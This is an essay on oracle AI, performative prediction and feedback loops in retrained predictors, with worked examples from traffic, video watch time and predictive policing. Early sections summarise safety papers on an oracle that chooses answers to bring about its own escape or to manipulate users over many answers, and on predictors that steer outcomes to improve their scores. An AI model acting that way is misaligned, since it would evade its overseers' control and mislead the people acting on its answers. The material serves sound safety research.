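# Time scale and the appearance of goal-directedness in repeated oracle querying

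## The question, the four time scales and a test for agency

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system built only to answer questions or make predictions, with people acting on the answers. A weather model that outputs tomorrow's chance of rain is an oracle, and so would be a far more capable system that could answer almost any question in plain language. Researchers contrast oracles with agents, which act to bring about some outcome. The two are easy to tell apart over a single question and answer, but harder when people use the same oracle for months, act on its answers, and then train its successor on data that their actions helped to produce. The answers can then shift from round to round as if they served a goal, even though the designers asked only for correct answers. The question is whether anything in such a loop chooses answers for their effects, and over what time scale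 one has to look to tell.

### Why an oracle might be safer than an agent

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), an early paper on the idea, describes an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It concludes that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) gives the usual reason to hope an oracle is safer, which is that it can influence the world only through its user. The user can check an answer or ignore it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) adds that designers can build question-answering systems without long-term goals.

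Another argument concerns what determines the output. If somebody blocks the outcome an agent is aiming at, the agent changes its outputs to reach that outcome some other way. An ideal oracle's outputs depend only on the truth, so a listener who plans to use the answer differently gets the same answer and brings about a different outcome. The argument fails where the truth itself depends on the answer, which is a large exception.

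Researchers still pursue the idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) argued that the industry's push towards generalist agents is dangerous and proposed a non-agentic system, Scientist AI, as a foundation for safe superintelligence. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the centre of that design as a "deliberately non-agentic" Predictor, which estimates the probability of events and the consequences of possible actions. Other software may take the actions. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and the Predictor would forecast the consequences.

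Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, grant that perfect confinement might leave an AI no channel except its answers, but point out that it can still affect the world through those. They deliberately model a worst case, in which the oracle maximises reward, gets the most reward by escaping, and has at least one possible output that would lead to its release. Any intelligent oracle in that position would choose that output. *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes a milder case, in which the system doesn't need to want to escape. Someone asks it for the price of a share one week from now. Whoever learns the answer will take it into account when trading, so the answer affects the price it predicts. A system whose only objective is accuracy therefore has a way to affect the world that also affects its score.

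Some of the precautions in these papers already take time into account. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists resetting the oracle after every question, to prevent it from slowly manipulating the user over many answers. For one of their designs, Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle's reward cover only its next output, because a series of individually harmless answers could add up to an escape. Both measures guard against a system that already has a goal and would pursue it across questions. They leave open what happens when the system has no such goal but its answers have lasting effects on the world, and those effects carry into the next training run.

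### One traffic question at four time scales

Suppose a commuter asks a navigation app which road home will be quiet. The app predicts light traffic on the river road, and the commuter takes it. Several hundred other drivers who saw the same prediction do too, and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic as its example of a self-negating prediction because a forecast of low traffic draws drivers in. The phones in the cars report their speeds, and the app stores the reports. Here, a feedback loop means that an answer changes the world and the changed world shapes later answers. The app only answered, and the drivers closed the loop by acting on what they read.

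One can look at this loop over four spans of time.

The shortest time scale is the *single answer*. A fixed function takes in the question, the hour and the current speeds, and outputs a prediction. Later events can't change that prediction. If the app chooses an answer for its effects at this scale, that choice must happen within the computation, for instance in a part that predicts how drivers will react and takes that into account.

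A *deployment with fixed weights* lasts from one training run to the next. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that store what a model has learned. Engineers leave them unchanged for some weeks, but the inputs keep changing. Ten minutes after the first prediction, the live speeds on the river road reflect the cars that the app sent there, and the same function now favours the hill road. An onlooker with a map of the city could easily think a dispatcher was spreading cars evenly over the two roads, but the pattern arises only because earlier answers affect later inputs.

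Another time scale is that of *successive retrainings*. At the end of the month, the engineers retrain the model on the trips it has logged, many of which its forecasts influenced. The new model has learned that the river road is slow at six o'clock, so it forecasts slow traffic there. Drivers avoid the road, and next month's logs show it nearly empty.

The longest time scale is *selection among versions or training procedures*. The company may use several versions of the model, or several ways of training one, and keep whichever scores best. If the score is forecast error, a version whose forecasts happen to calm the traffic has an advantage, since calm traffic is easier to predict. It can be selected for this reason even if no step in its training rewarded calming traffic.

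Each time scale is nested inside the next, and a finding at one scale does not carry over to another. For example, the function that produces a single answer may not be goal-directed at all, even when the yearly process that replaces that function is.

### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test that can help decide where in this stack an agent sits. Under this adaptation test, a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its outputs affected the world differently. A firm passes because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

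Their smallest worked example has a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance is therefore *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, while choosing left gives a chance of 0.30. The same formula gives the better choice for other values of *p* and *q*.

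| Chance of moving as chosen (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Moving the cheese reverses the better choice, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. Doing both at once makes the original choice better again. A mouse that learns of the changes and adjusts to them passes the test. Smaller changes may not affect behaviour. If *p* drops only to 0.6, choosing to go right still succeeds 58% of the time, so even an ideal mouse still goes right. The experimenter therefore needs interventions large enough to change which policy is best, and a system's failure to respond to one small change is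 only weak evidence against agency.

To formalize this, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's position is an ordinary variable, and its mechanism is the slipperiness of the ice. Whether the mouse gets the cheese is also an ordinary variable, and its mechanism is the distribution of the cheese over the two squares. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The sign of agency is a causal arrow from one mechanism to another. In this example, changing the distribution of the cheese changes the decision rule.

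That arrow only makes sense over many rounds. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone putting the mouse into the grid repeatedly, with the mouse able to learn only from earlier episodes. An intervention on a mechanism then holds in every episode, and the experimenter measures the result after learning has settled. Moving the cheese during one episode is a different kind of intervention, because the mouse has no chance to adapt to it. So the test has a time scale built in. A mechanism is whatever stays fixed within an episode and can vary between long runs of episodes.

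Two further experiments show what the adaptation is for. In one, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so the mouse ends up on the left or right whatever it chooses. Its decision rule then stops responding to where the cheese is, because its choice makes no difference. In the other, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. An algorithm in the paper uses results like these to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

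The less obvious verdicts concern machines. If someone replaces the heater a thermostat controls with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the device on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the device, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, the same way. The learned policy is frozen after training and will not adjust if its actions start to have other effects, so in general it is not an agent. They do count the training process as an agent, because training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

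The test gives different answers for the navigation app at different time scales. Between retrainings, the forecasting function is like the thermostat, but the monthly cycle of logging and refitting adapts.

The words "in general" in the verdict on frozen policies matter for language models. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), a follow-up that shares several authors with *Discovering Agents*, treats adaptation as a matter of degree and speed, which experimenters could measure by intervening at different time scales. A person who feels the cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. The paper uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ladder of creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. It places language models on the top rung, partly because users can teach them things in the prompt,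 the text a model receives as input. A model with fixed weights can therefore change its behavior during a conversation, so it may be too hasty to conclude that it is not an agent because it is frozen.

Roman Leventov raised a related objection in response to the forum post that announced *Discovering Agents*. He argued that people, and any system capable of reflection, can switch policy in response to a single event, which blurs the line between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Another reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author of the paper replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, which makes it an agentic decision by evolution. The co-author was also interested in the idea of "proper agents" that are agentic in themselves, and conceded that nobody can yet run the test as an automatic search for agents. In the co-author's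 view, the test is valuable mainly because the experiment could be run in principle.

The objection is weak for many oracles. A traffic model's policy is its weights, for example, and the engineers know when they last changed them. The objection is much stronger for a language model that reads its own earlier answers and their results.

### Tracking and steering

At the scale of retraining, however, the adaptation test is too permissive, because any trained predictor passes it. Consider a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature. If the climate shifts, or if the weather service changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius, retraining will produce a model with different answers. If someone scores the answers at random, retraining will no longer fit the model to the weather. These are the same experiments as with the mouse, and they give the same kind of result, with the forecast as the decision and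 its accuracy as the goal. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a thermometer. A manufacturer would have made it slightly differently for a different temperature scale, so their algorithm can label the thermometer as a decision aimed at correct readings, a label they call "not unreasonable".

It is not unreasonable, but nobody worries about thermometers. A thermometer cannot improve its reading by warming the room, and a weather forecast cannot improve its score by bringing rain. The traffic forecast and the share price are different, because there the answer can reach the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner work on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict, and they observe that a predictor in this position has two ways to do well. Let φ be the predictor now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Write D(φ) for the data that the world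 produces while φ is in use, and Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average error of θ on those data. The error that θ will make in its own deployment then splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the plus sign measures how well θ fits the current world. The bracket measures how much easier or harder the world becomes for θ to predict once people start acting on θ's answers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by fitting current conditions "learning" and reducing it by changing the world "steering".

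An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. An oracle forecasts a share price, and its error is the squared gap between forecast and price. When it announces 100, traders ignore it, and the price ends the week around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, for an average error of 100. If it announced 120, traders would treat that as the proper price and trade towards it, and the price would end around 120 with a standard deviation of 2, for an average error of 4. While the oracle is still announcing 100, a candidate forecast of 120 has an average error of 500 against actual prices, so the bracket is 4 − 500 = −496. An engineer who refits the forecast on past prices will stay at 100, while a process that seeks the lowest error after deployment will move to 120.

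*Tracking* means changing answers to fit outcomes, whatever caused those outcomes. *Steering* means producing answers because of their effect on outcomes. An oracle that announced 120 by mistake would move the market just as far, but it would not be steering, because it did not give that answer for its effect. The goal of steering does not have to be accuracy. *Performative Power* (2022), which drew the distinction between learning and steering earlier, notes that it applies to optimisation objectives in general, so a company could also steer towards clicks or sales.

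The adaptation test does not separate the two at the retraining scale. If drivers begin to heed the navigation app more than they used to, its answers affect traffic differently, the logged travel times change, and the refitted model gives different forecasts. Read literally, the test counts this as adapting to a change in the model's own influence. But the model has only fitted the logs, as it would have if roadworks had caused the same delays.

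A narrower experiment does separate them. At first, the traders ignore the oracle whatever it announces, so 100 is the best forecast by any standard. The experimenter then changes only what would happen after an announcement of 120. A tracking oracle stays at 100, because the results of announcing 100 are the same as before and give it no new data to fit. A steering oracle moves to 120 if it has some way to learn of the change, just as the mouse had to learn that someone had moved the cheese.

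The ways of finding this out depend on the time scale. Within a single answer, the only way is to model how the listeners will react. Over a deployment, the results of earlier answers may appear in the input. Retraining on logs provides a record of what followed earlier versions' answers, but no information about answers that no version has tried. Selection among versions requires no knowledge of traders. If one version happens to announce 120 and the company compares each version's error in the market that version helped to make, the score already includes the bracket.

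## A watch-time predictor retrained on viewing it has influenced

A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and puts the videos with the highest predictions in the most prominent places on the page. People watch a video more when it is prominent, so the prediction partly causes the watch time it predicts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses this case in a simple model of repeatedly retraining a predictor on behaviour it has influenced.

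In Hardt's model, a video's average watch time is the sum of two parts. The first does not depend on the prediction and might reflect the video's quality. The second is the current prediction times β, which measures how strongly predictions influence viewing. Suppose the first part is 2 minutes and β is 0.5. If the platform predicts 10 minutes, it promotes the video heavily, and visitors watch for 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes on average. The engineers retrain on those logs, so the next prediction is 7 minutes. The platform then promotes the video less, and visitors watch for 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 minutes on average.

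| Retrainings so far | Prediction, starting from 10 | Prediction, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.38 | 3.75 |

Both series approach 4, and each retraining halves the remaining distance. Once the prediction is 4, visitors watch for 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 minutes, so retraining changes nothing. The prediction is then correct, but half of the viewing happens only because the platform predicted it.

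### The distribution map and the stable point

This calculation is a special case of the framework in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning. Standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source, whatever model is in use. The framework replaces that source with D(θ), the data that the world produces while model θ is in use, where D is called the *distribution map*. On the video platform, D(θ) covers both which videos visitors come across and how long they watch them. The engineers do not know the map and can only deploy a model and see what data come back.

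Their formal version of retraining is *repeated risk minimisation*. At each round, the engineers choose the model with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

A *stable point* is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, because it already fits the data its own deployment produces. In the example, the stable point is the prediction of 4 minutes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the resulting data contains no evidence against the model. Another model might still do better once deployed, so a stable point need not be the performative optimum.

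### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/s. Each constant limits one step of the retraining loop.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
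- γ is the *strong convexity* of the error. It measures how sharply the error curves upwards as a model moves away from the best fit. A large γ holds the best fit firmly in place.
- s is the *smoothness* of the error. It limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data change. With a large s, a small shift in the data can pull the best fit a long way.

If the engineers change the deployed model by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the best fit to those data moves by at most εs/γ. When εs/γ is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most that factor. For squared error on a single number, γ and s both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. An extra minute of predicted watch time adds half a minute of viewing, so ε is 0.5 and the distance in the table halves with each retraining.

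Now let β be 1.2, so that an extra minute of prediction adds more than a minute of viewing. Starting from 10, the predictions go to 14, 18.8 and 24.56. Starting from 0, they go to 2, 4.4 and 7.28. The length of the video would soon limit real viewing, but until then retraining makes the predictions grow without settling.

Retraining can also fail because people respond abruptly. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the next prediction is 1, which produces an outcome of 0, and so on forever. No prediction is stable. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a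 threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to let the institution switch at random among several models. In the example with the cutoff at one half, suppose it predicts 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so that half the outcomes are ones and half are zeros. The average squared error is 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the best single prediction on the same outcomes, so retraining would gain almost nothing. They prove that many ordinary learning methods produce stable mixtures of this kind however people respond. In this example, fitting all the outcomes collected so far, instead of only the latest one, is enough to produce one. Starting from 0, the predictions then go to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and approach one half.

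A second paper by the same authors, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), calls the older conditions on influence "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice". It also counts the models an institution must deploy to reach a stable mixture. For high accuracy and the least favourable responses, that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters in the model. Modern models have millions of parameters, while a large platform might manage a few dozen deployments a year. An observer of a real platform may therefore be watching a series that has not yet stabilized.

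### Viewers who respond gradually

Under the distribution map, the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) drops this assumption and lets the next data depend on both the current model and the previous state of the population.

In one of their examples, only a fraction of the population responds to the current model in each round, while the rest behave as before. If half of the viewing responds each time, the watch-time series starts at 10 and goes to 8.5, then 7.38, then 6.53. It still approaches 4, but more slowly.

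Memory can also turn a stable loop into an unstable one. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (prediction). After retraining, the prediction equals the previous outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 2ε × (previous outcome). With ε = 0.6, a population without memory would settle at 2.5. With memory, a series that starts at 1 goes to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and never settles. Brown and colleagues therefore need a stricter condition, ε(1 + s/γ) < 1. For squared error, this means ε must be below one half.

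They also simulated loan applicants in three groups that learned about new models at different speeds. When the lender waited for every group to catch up before retraining, it needed fewer retrainings at the two weaker of three response strengths, but more time overall at all three. How quickly such a series seems to home in on a value depends on whether one counts retrainings or months. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to check in practice that a population follows a fixed rule of this kind, so they recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements.

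### Strong influence and the stable signal

Hardt is mainly concerned with the case the older theorem excludes, where predictions strongly influence viewing. The remedy is to penalise large predictions, a standard technique in machine learning. The engineers minimise the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction, so the best prediction is the average logged watch time divided by 1 + δ.

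With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, each new prediction is (2 + 1.2 × the old one)/2. From 10, the series now goes to 7, 5.2 and 4.12, and from 0 it goes to 1, 1.6 and 1.96. Both approach 2.5. In general, the limit is the independent part divided by 1 + δ − β, and the series converges to it when β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Engineers can therefore make the series converge under positive influence of any strength by choosing a large enough penalty. But the predictions are no longer accurate. When the platform predicts 2.5 minutes, visitors watch for 2 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 5 minutes, twice the prediction, and further retraining doesn't correct the error.

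The predictions still rank the videos in order of their independent parts. Under the same β and δ, videos with independent parts of 1, 2 and 3 minutes end up with predictions of 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 minutes. Hardt calls the independent part the *stable signal* and proves that penalised retraining converges to a multiple of it if the signal is not zero and the penalty is large enough.

A platform that only needs a ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. The predictions for all videos can be pictured as a single arrow with one coordinate per video. Hardt proves that, for positive influence of any strength, this arrow turns towards the arrow of the stable signal unless the two start in exactly opposite directions. If α is the strength of the signal, each retraining multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most β/(α + β). In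 Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, so this factor is 0.9. If the arrows start at right angles, 22 retrainings bring them within about 11 degrees of each other, which could take less than a year at a few dozen deployments a year.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The independent part and the influence add up, and the influence is proportional to the prediction. Hardt extends the result to some curved responses, but only with an error measure that matches the curve.
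- Each retraining finds the exact best fit, as if from unlimited data. A separate result covers linear models that learn from one example at a time.
- The mix of videos that visitors see may change in any way, as long as no kind of video disappears. A platform that stops showing videos with low predictions breaks this assumption, and a video with an unlucky start may then never recover.
- Predictions influence every video equally strongly.

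The ranking depends on that last assumption. Suppose video A has an independent part of 2 minutes and a β of 0.5, while video B has an independent part of 3 minutes and a β of 0.2. Without a penalty, A settles at 4 and B at 3.75, so A ranks higher even though people would watch it less on its own. A penalty of δ = 1 puts B ahead again, with A at 1.33 and B at 1.67. Hardt covers such unequal effects and notes that the stable point may then not align with the signal. The signal can also include things other than quality, such as a misleading thumbnail that keeps people watching wherever the video appears.

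### Why the series resembles a search for a goal

Someone who saw only the table might reasonably conclude that the platform was trying to reach 4. The series reaches 4 from both above and below, and if an engineer replaced the model with one that predicted 50, the predictions would fall back toward 4.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls a system with this pattern an *optimizing system*, one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. The platform, its viewers and the retraining procedure together fit this definition when β is 0.5.

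Flint's definition is deliberately wider than goal-directed agency, though, and also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. To show what a goal would add, Flint imagines a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but the robot lifts it over. The watch-time series behaves like the ball alone, because nothing in the loop acts to return it to 4 minutes after a change. If the platform stops using predictions to place videos, β falls to 0 and the series drifts to 2 minutes. If the independent part rises from 2 to 3 minutes, the series moves to 6.

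Each update computes the average watch time in the latest logs, divided by 1 + δ if there is a penalty. The calculation doesn't use the number 4, β, or any forecast of how viewers will react to the new model. The series approaches 4 because 4 is the only prediction that equals the average watch time it produces.

Convergence to a prediction of 4 minutes would be compatible with steering. If individual watch times vary around their average by the same amount whatever the platform predicts, 4 also gives the lowest error after deployment, so a process that chose predictions for their effect on its own accuracy would end up there too. Retraining and steering lead to different predictions when β is 1.2 and there is no penalty. Retraining then raises the prediction from 10 to 14 to 18.8, and the prediction falls short of the average watch time by 4 minutes, then 4.8, then 5.76. Each retraining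 removes the average error on the old logs but produces a larger one in use. A process steering for accuracy would instead lower the prediction to zero and keep it there, where the gap is only 2 minutes.

The series does not steer towards higher watch time either. When β is 0.5 and the first prediction is 10, average viewing falls from 7 minutes to 5.5 and then to 4.75, and retraining does not stop the decline. The company presumably promotes videos with high predictions because it wants people to watch more, but that aim is built into the rule for placing videos, not the retraining step.

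### Where the adaptation happens

When it gives a single answer, the predictor is a fixed function from a video's features to a number of minutes. In Hardt's model, that number is the average watch time logged for videos with those features, apart from the effect of the penalty, so computing it involves no reasoning about what viewers will do next.

During a deployment, the model's weights stay fixed, and so does its prediction for a given video. If viewers respond gradually, watch time keeps drifting for weeks while the model still predicts 10, and only the viewers are adapting. If the engineers gave the model recent view counts as an input, earlier predictions would affect later ones, as in the navigation app.

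The series adapts over successive retrainings. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its limit falls from 4 to 2.67, which is enough to pass a literal reading of the adaptation test. Cutting the link between a choice and its effects, as Kenton and colleagues imagined for the mouse, helps to identify what the series is adapting to. Suppose the platform keeps making and scoring predictions but places videos at random. The mouse stopped responding to the cheese, but the predictor still responds to viewing habits. If the independent part rises from 2 to 3 minutes, so does the retrained prediction. It stops responding only if the engineers also stop scoring it against the logs. So if the retraining process has a goal at all, it is to fit the logs, and influencing viewers is not a means to that goal.

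The narrower experiment with untried answers also shows tracking. Suppose that, after the series has settled at 4 minutes, a prediction of 8 would trigger a promotion that makes every visitor watch for exactly 8 minutes. Retraining keeps the prediction at 4, although a prediction of 8 would be perfectly accurate and would double the viewing.

However, the records of successive models contain information that a steering process could use. Hardt shows how to recover the strength of the influence, β, from three models in a row. In the series 10, 7, 5.5, the prediction changes by −3 and then by −1.5, so β is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The independent part is 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 2. Ordinary retraining doesn't use these two numbers, but an engineer who has them can skip the remaining retrainings and go straight to 4. They would also let someone work out which prediction would keep people watching longest, as long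 as the response stayed linear.

In Hardt's model, a person sets the penalty, and there is no selection among versions. A company might instead try several penalties and keep the one that led to the most viewing. With β at 0.5, a penalty of 1 leads to a prediction of 1.33 minutes and actual viewing of 2.67 minutes, while with no penalty both are 4 minutes. The company would then drop the penalty because the resulting predictions led people to watch more.

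## A crime forecast that decides where police look for crime

In the watch-time model, the platform keeps collecting data on every kind of video, so retraining can correct a bad first prediction. Police don't have such complete data on crime, because they discover many offences only when an officer is nearby. A forecast that sends officers to one street instead of another therefore affects which offences are recorded, and the next forecast uses those records.

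Place-based predictive policing works this way. Software ranks small areas by predicted crime, and patrols visit the areas at the top of the list. PredPol, one of the first commercial systems in the United States, divides a city into boxes 500 feet square. Its published model treats crimes like earthquakes that cause aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the predicted crime rate in a box at time t, μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of past recorded crimes in the box. Each crime immediately raises the predicted rate, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. θ is the total number of further crimes expected from each one. The formula does not account for where officers were looking. Since past records are inputs, a newly recorded crime can change tomorrow's ranking even if nobody re-estimates μ, θ and ω. The loop can therefore run within a deployment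 as well as across retrainings.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate where drug crime really happened, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city (Isaac describes the design in *Human in the Loop*, 2018). Estimated drug users were spread across Oakland, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated around West Oakland and Fruitvale, whose residents were mostly non-white and poor. The algorithm mostly picked those areas. Police following its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

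A single forecast from skewed records is enough to produce that result, without a loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac added a 20% chance each day that patrols would discover additional crimes in a targeted area. The algorithm's predicted odds of crime in the targeted areas then kept rising relative to the rest. But the extra discoveries were an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, not that they do. The study also did not involve predictions that PredPol had actually made, as The Markup (2021) noted.

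Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. About 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which made home addresses a reasonable proxy. Lum also argued that the feedback loop does not depend on that proxy, since even representative records would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts.

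### Two areas with the same crime rate

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to an urn model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and their proportions represent the crime statistics so far. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. A red ball sends the officer to A, and a black ball sends the officer to B.
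2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate in that area.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise, leave the urn unchanged.

The officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas, but a ball can be added only for the area the officer visits.

Suppose the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely in either area. If it happens in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next discovery has a two-thirds chance of being in A as well. After two discoveries, A's share of the balls is 75%, 50% or 25%, each with probability one third. In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols, even though their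 crime rates are equal.

The long-run share of red balls follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with ten of each colour, the final share is typically within about 11 percentage points of one half. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the final share is close to 62%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A long history of uneven records can therefore determine the long-run share almost completely, even when the crime rates are equal.

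A's share does not drift systematically. With two red balls and one black, the next discovery raises A's share to 75% with probability two thirds and lowers it to 50% with probability one third. The average is 67%, the same as before. Chance moves the share early on, and the share settles because each additional ball changes it less.

### A slightly higher crime rate in one area

Now suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If x is A's current share of the balls, the chance that the next added ball is red is

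0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When x is 50%, the chance of another red ball is 47.6%, which happens to be A's true share of the crime. But when x reaches 47.6%, that chance falls to 45.2%, and so on. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100% with probability 1, although B has only slightly more crime.

The proof shows where the urn ends up but not how long it takes to get there. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, and one ignores chance, the number of red balls grows as 50 × (number of black balls/50)^(10/11). After 1,000 discovered crimes, A's share is still about 44%, and luck could easily move it by five points. For A's share to fall to 10%, the officer would have to discover more than a trillion crimes. No police force could observe this runaway effect at such similar crime rates unless something else sped it up.

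Discarding old records speeds it up. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, the second with 379, and a randomly chosen area with 7. The three areas had an estimated 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 drug crimes per day, respectively. The first area therefore had 87 times as many records as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime. In simulations of 1,000 days, the first area's share of patrols approached 100% against either of the others. Its share would have been 56.7% against the second area and 61.0% against the random one if patrols had been proportional to estimated crime.

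### Reported crime and the correction

Real systems also use crimes that residents report, including crimes in places where no officer was patrolling. If reports match the true crime rates and receive the same weight as discoveries, the urn no longer drifts toward sending every patrol to one area. The formula in the paper gives the first Oakland area a share of about 60% against the second, instead of the correct 56.7%, and 66% against the random area, instead of 61.0%. Some error remains because discoveries still come disproportionately from the area with more patrols. Ensign and colleagues suspect the real error would be larger, since patrols may also affect what people report.

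Their correction discards some of the discoveries. If the officer visits A 90% of the time, the system should keep a discovery from A with probability 10% and one from B with probability 90%. Suppose a visit to either area finds crime 10% of the time. In 100 days, the officer makes 90 visits to A and discovers nine crimes on average, of which the system keeps 0.9. The ten visits to B produce one discovery on average, and the system again keeps 0.9. The extra visits to A no longer inflate its statistics. The system could instead keep every discovery and give less weight to those from areas that patrols visit more often, a standard technique in survey statistics.

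| Records used | Long-run share of A, equal rates | Long-run share of A, rates of 10% in A and 11% in B |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries only | Depends on the start and early luck | 0% |
| Discoveries and reports, equally weighted | 50% | 46.4% |
| Discoveries only, corrected | 50% | 47.6% |

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm by filtering its inputs. Over 300 simulated runs of one year each, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely and did not converge to the right shares. The corrected forecasts stayed around the right shares but were still noisy. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, the correction will preserve that difference.

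### Does steady drift show a goal?

An observer who watched patrols shift towards one neighbourhood month after month might suspect that the system was built to target it. Changing the starting point is one way to check. When the crime rates differ and only discoveries count, the urn moves towards the area with more crime from any start that includes both colours. This looks more like goal-directed behaviour than what happens when the rates are equal, where the result depends on the start.

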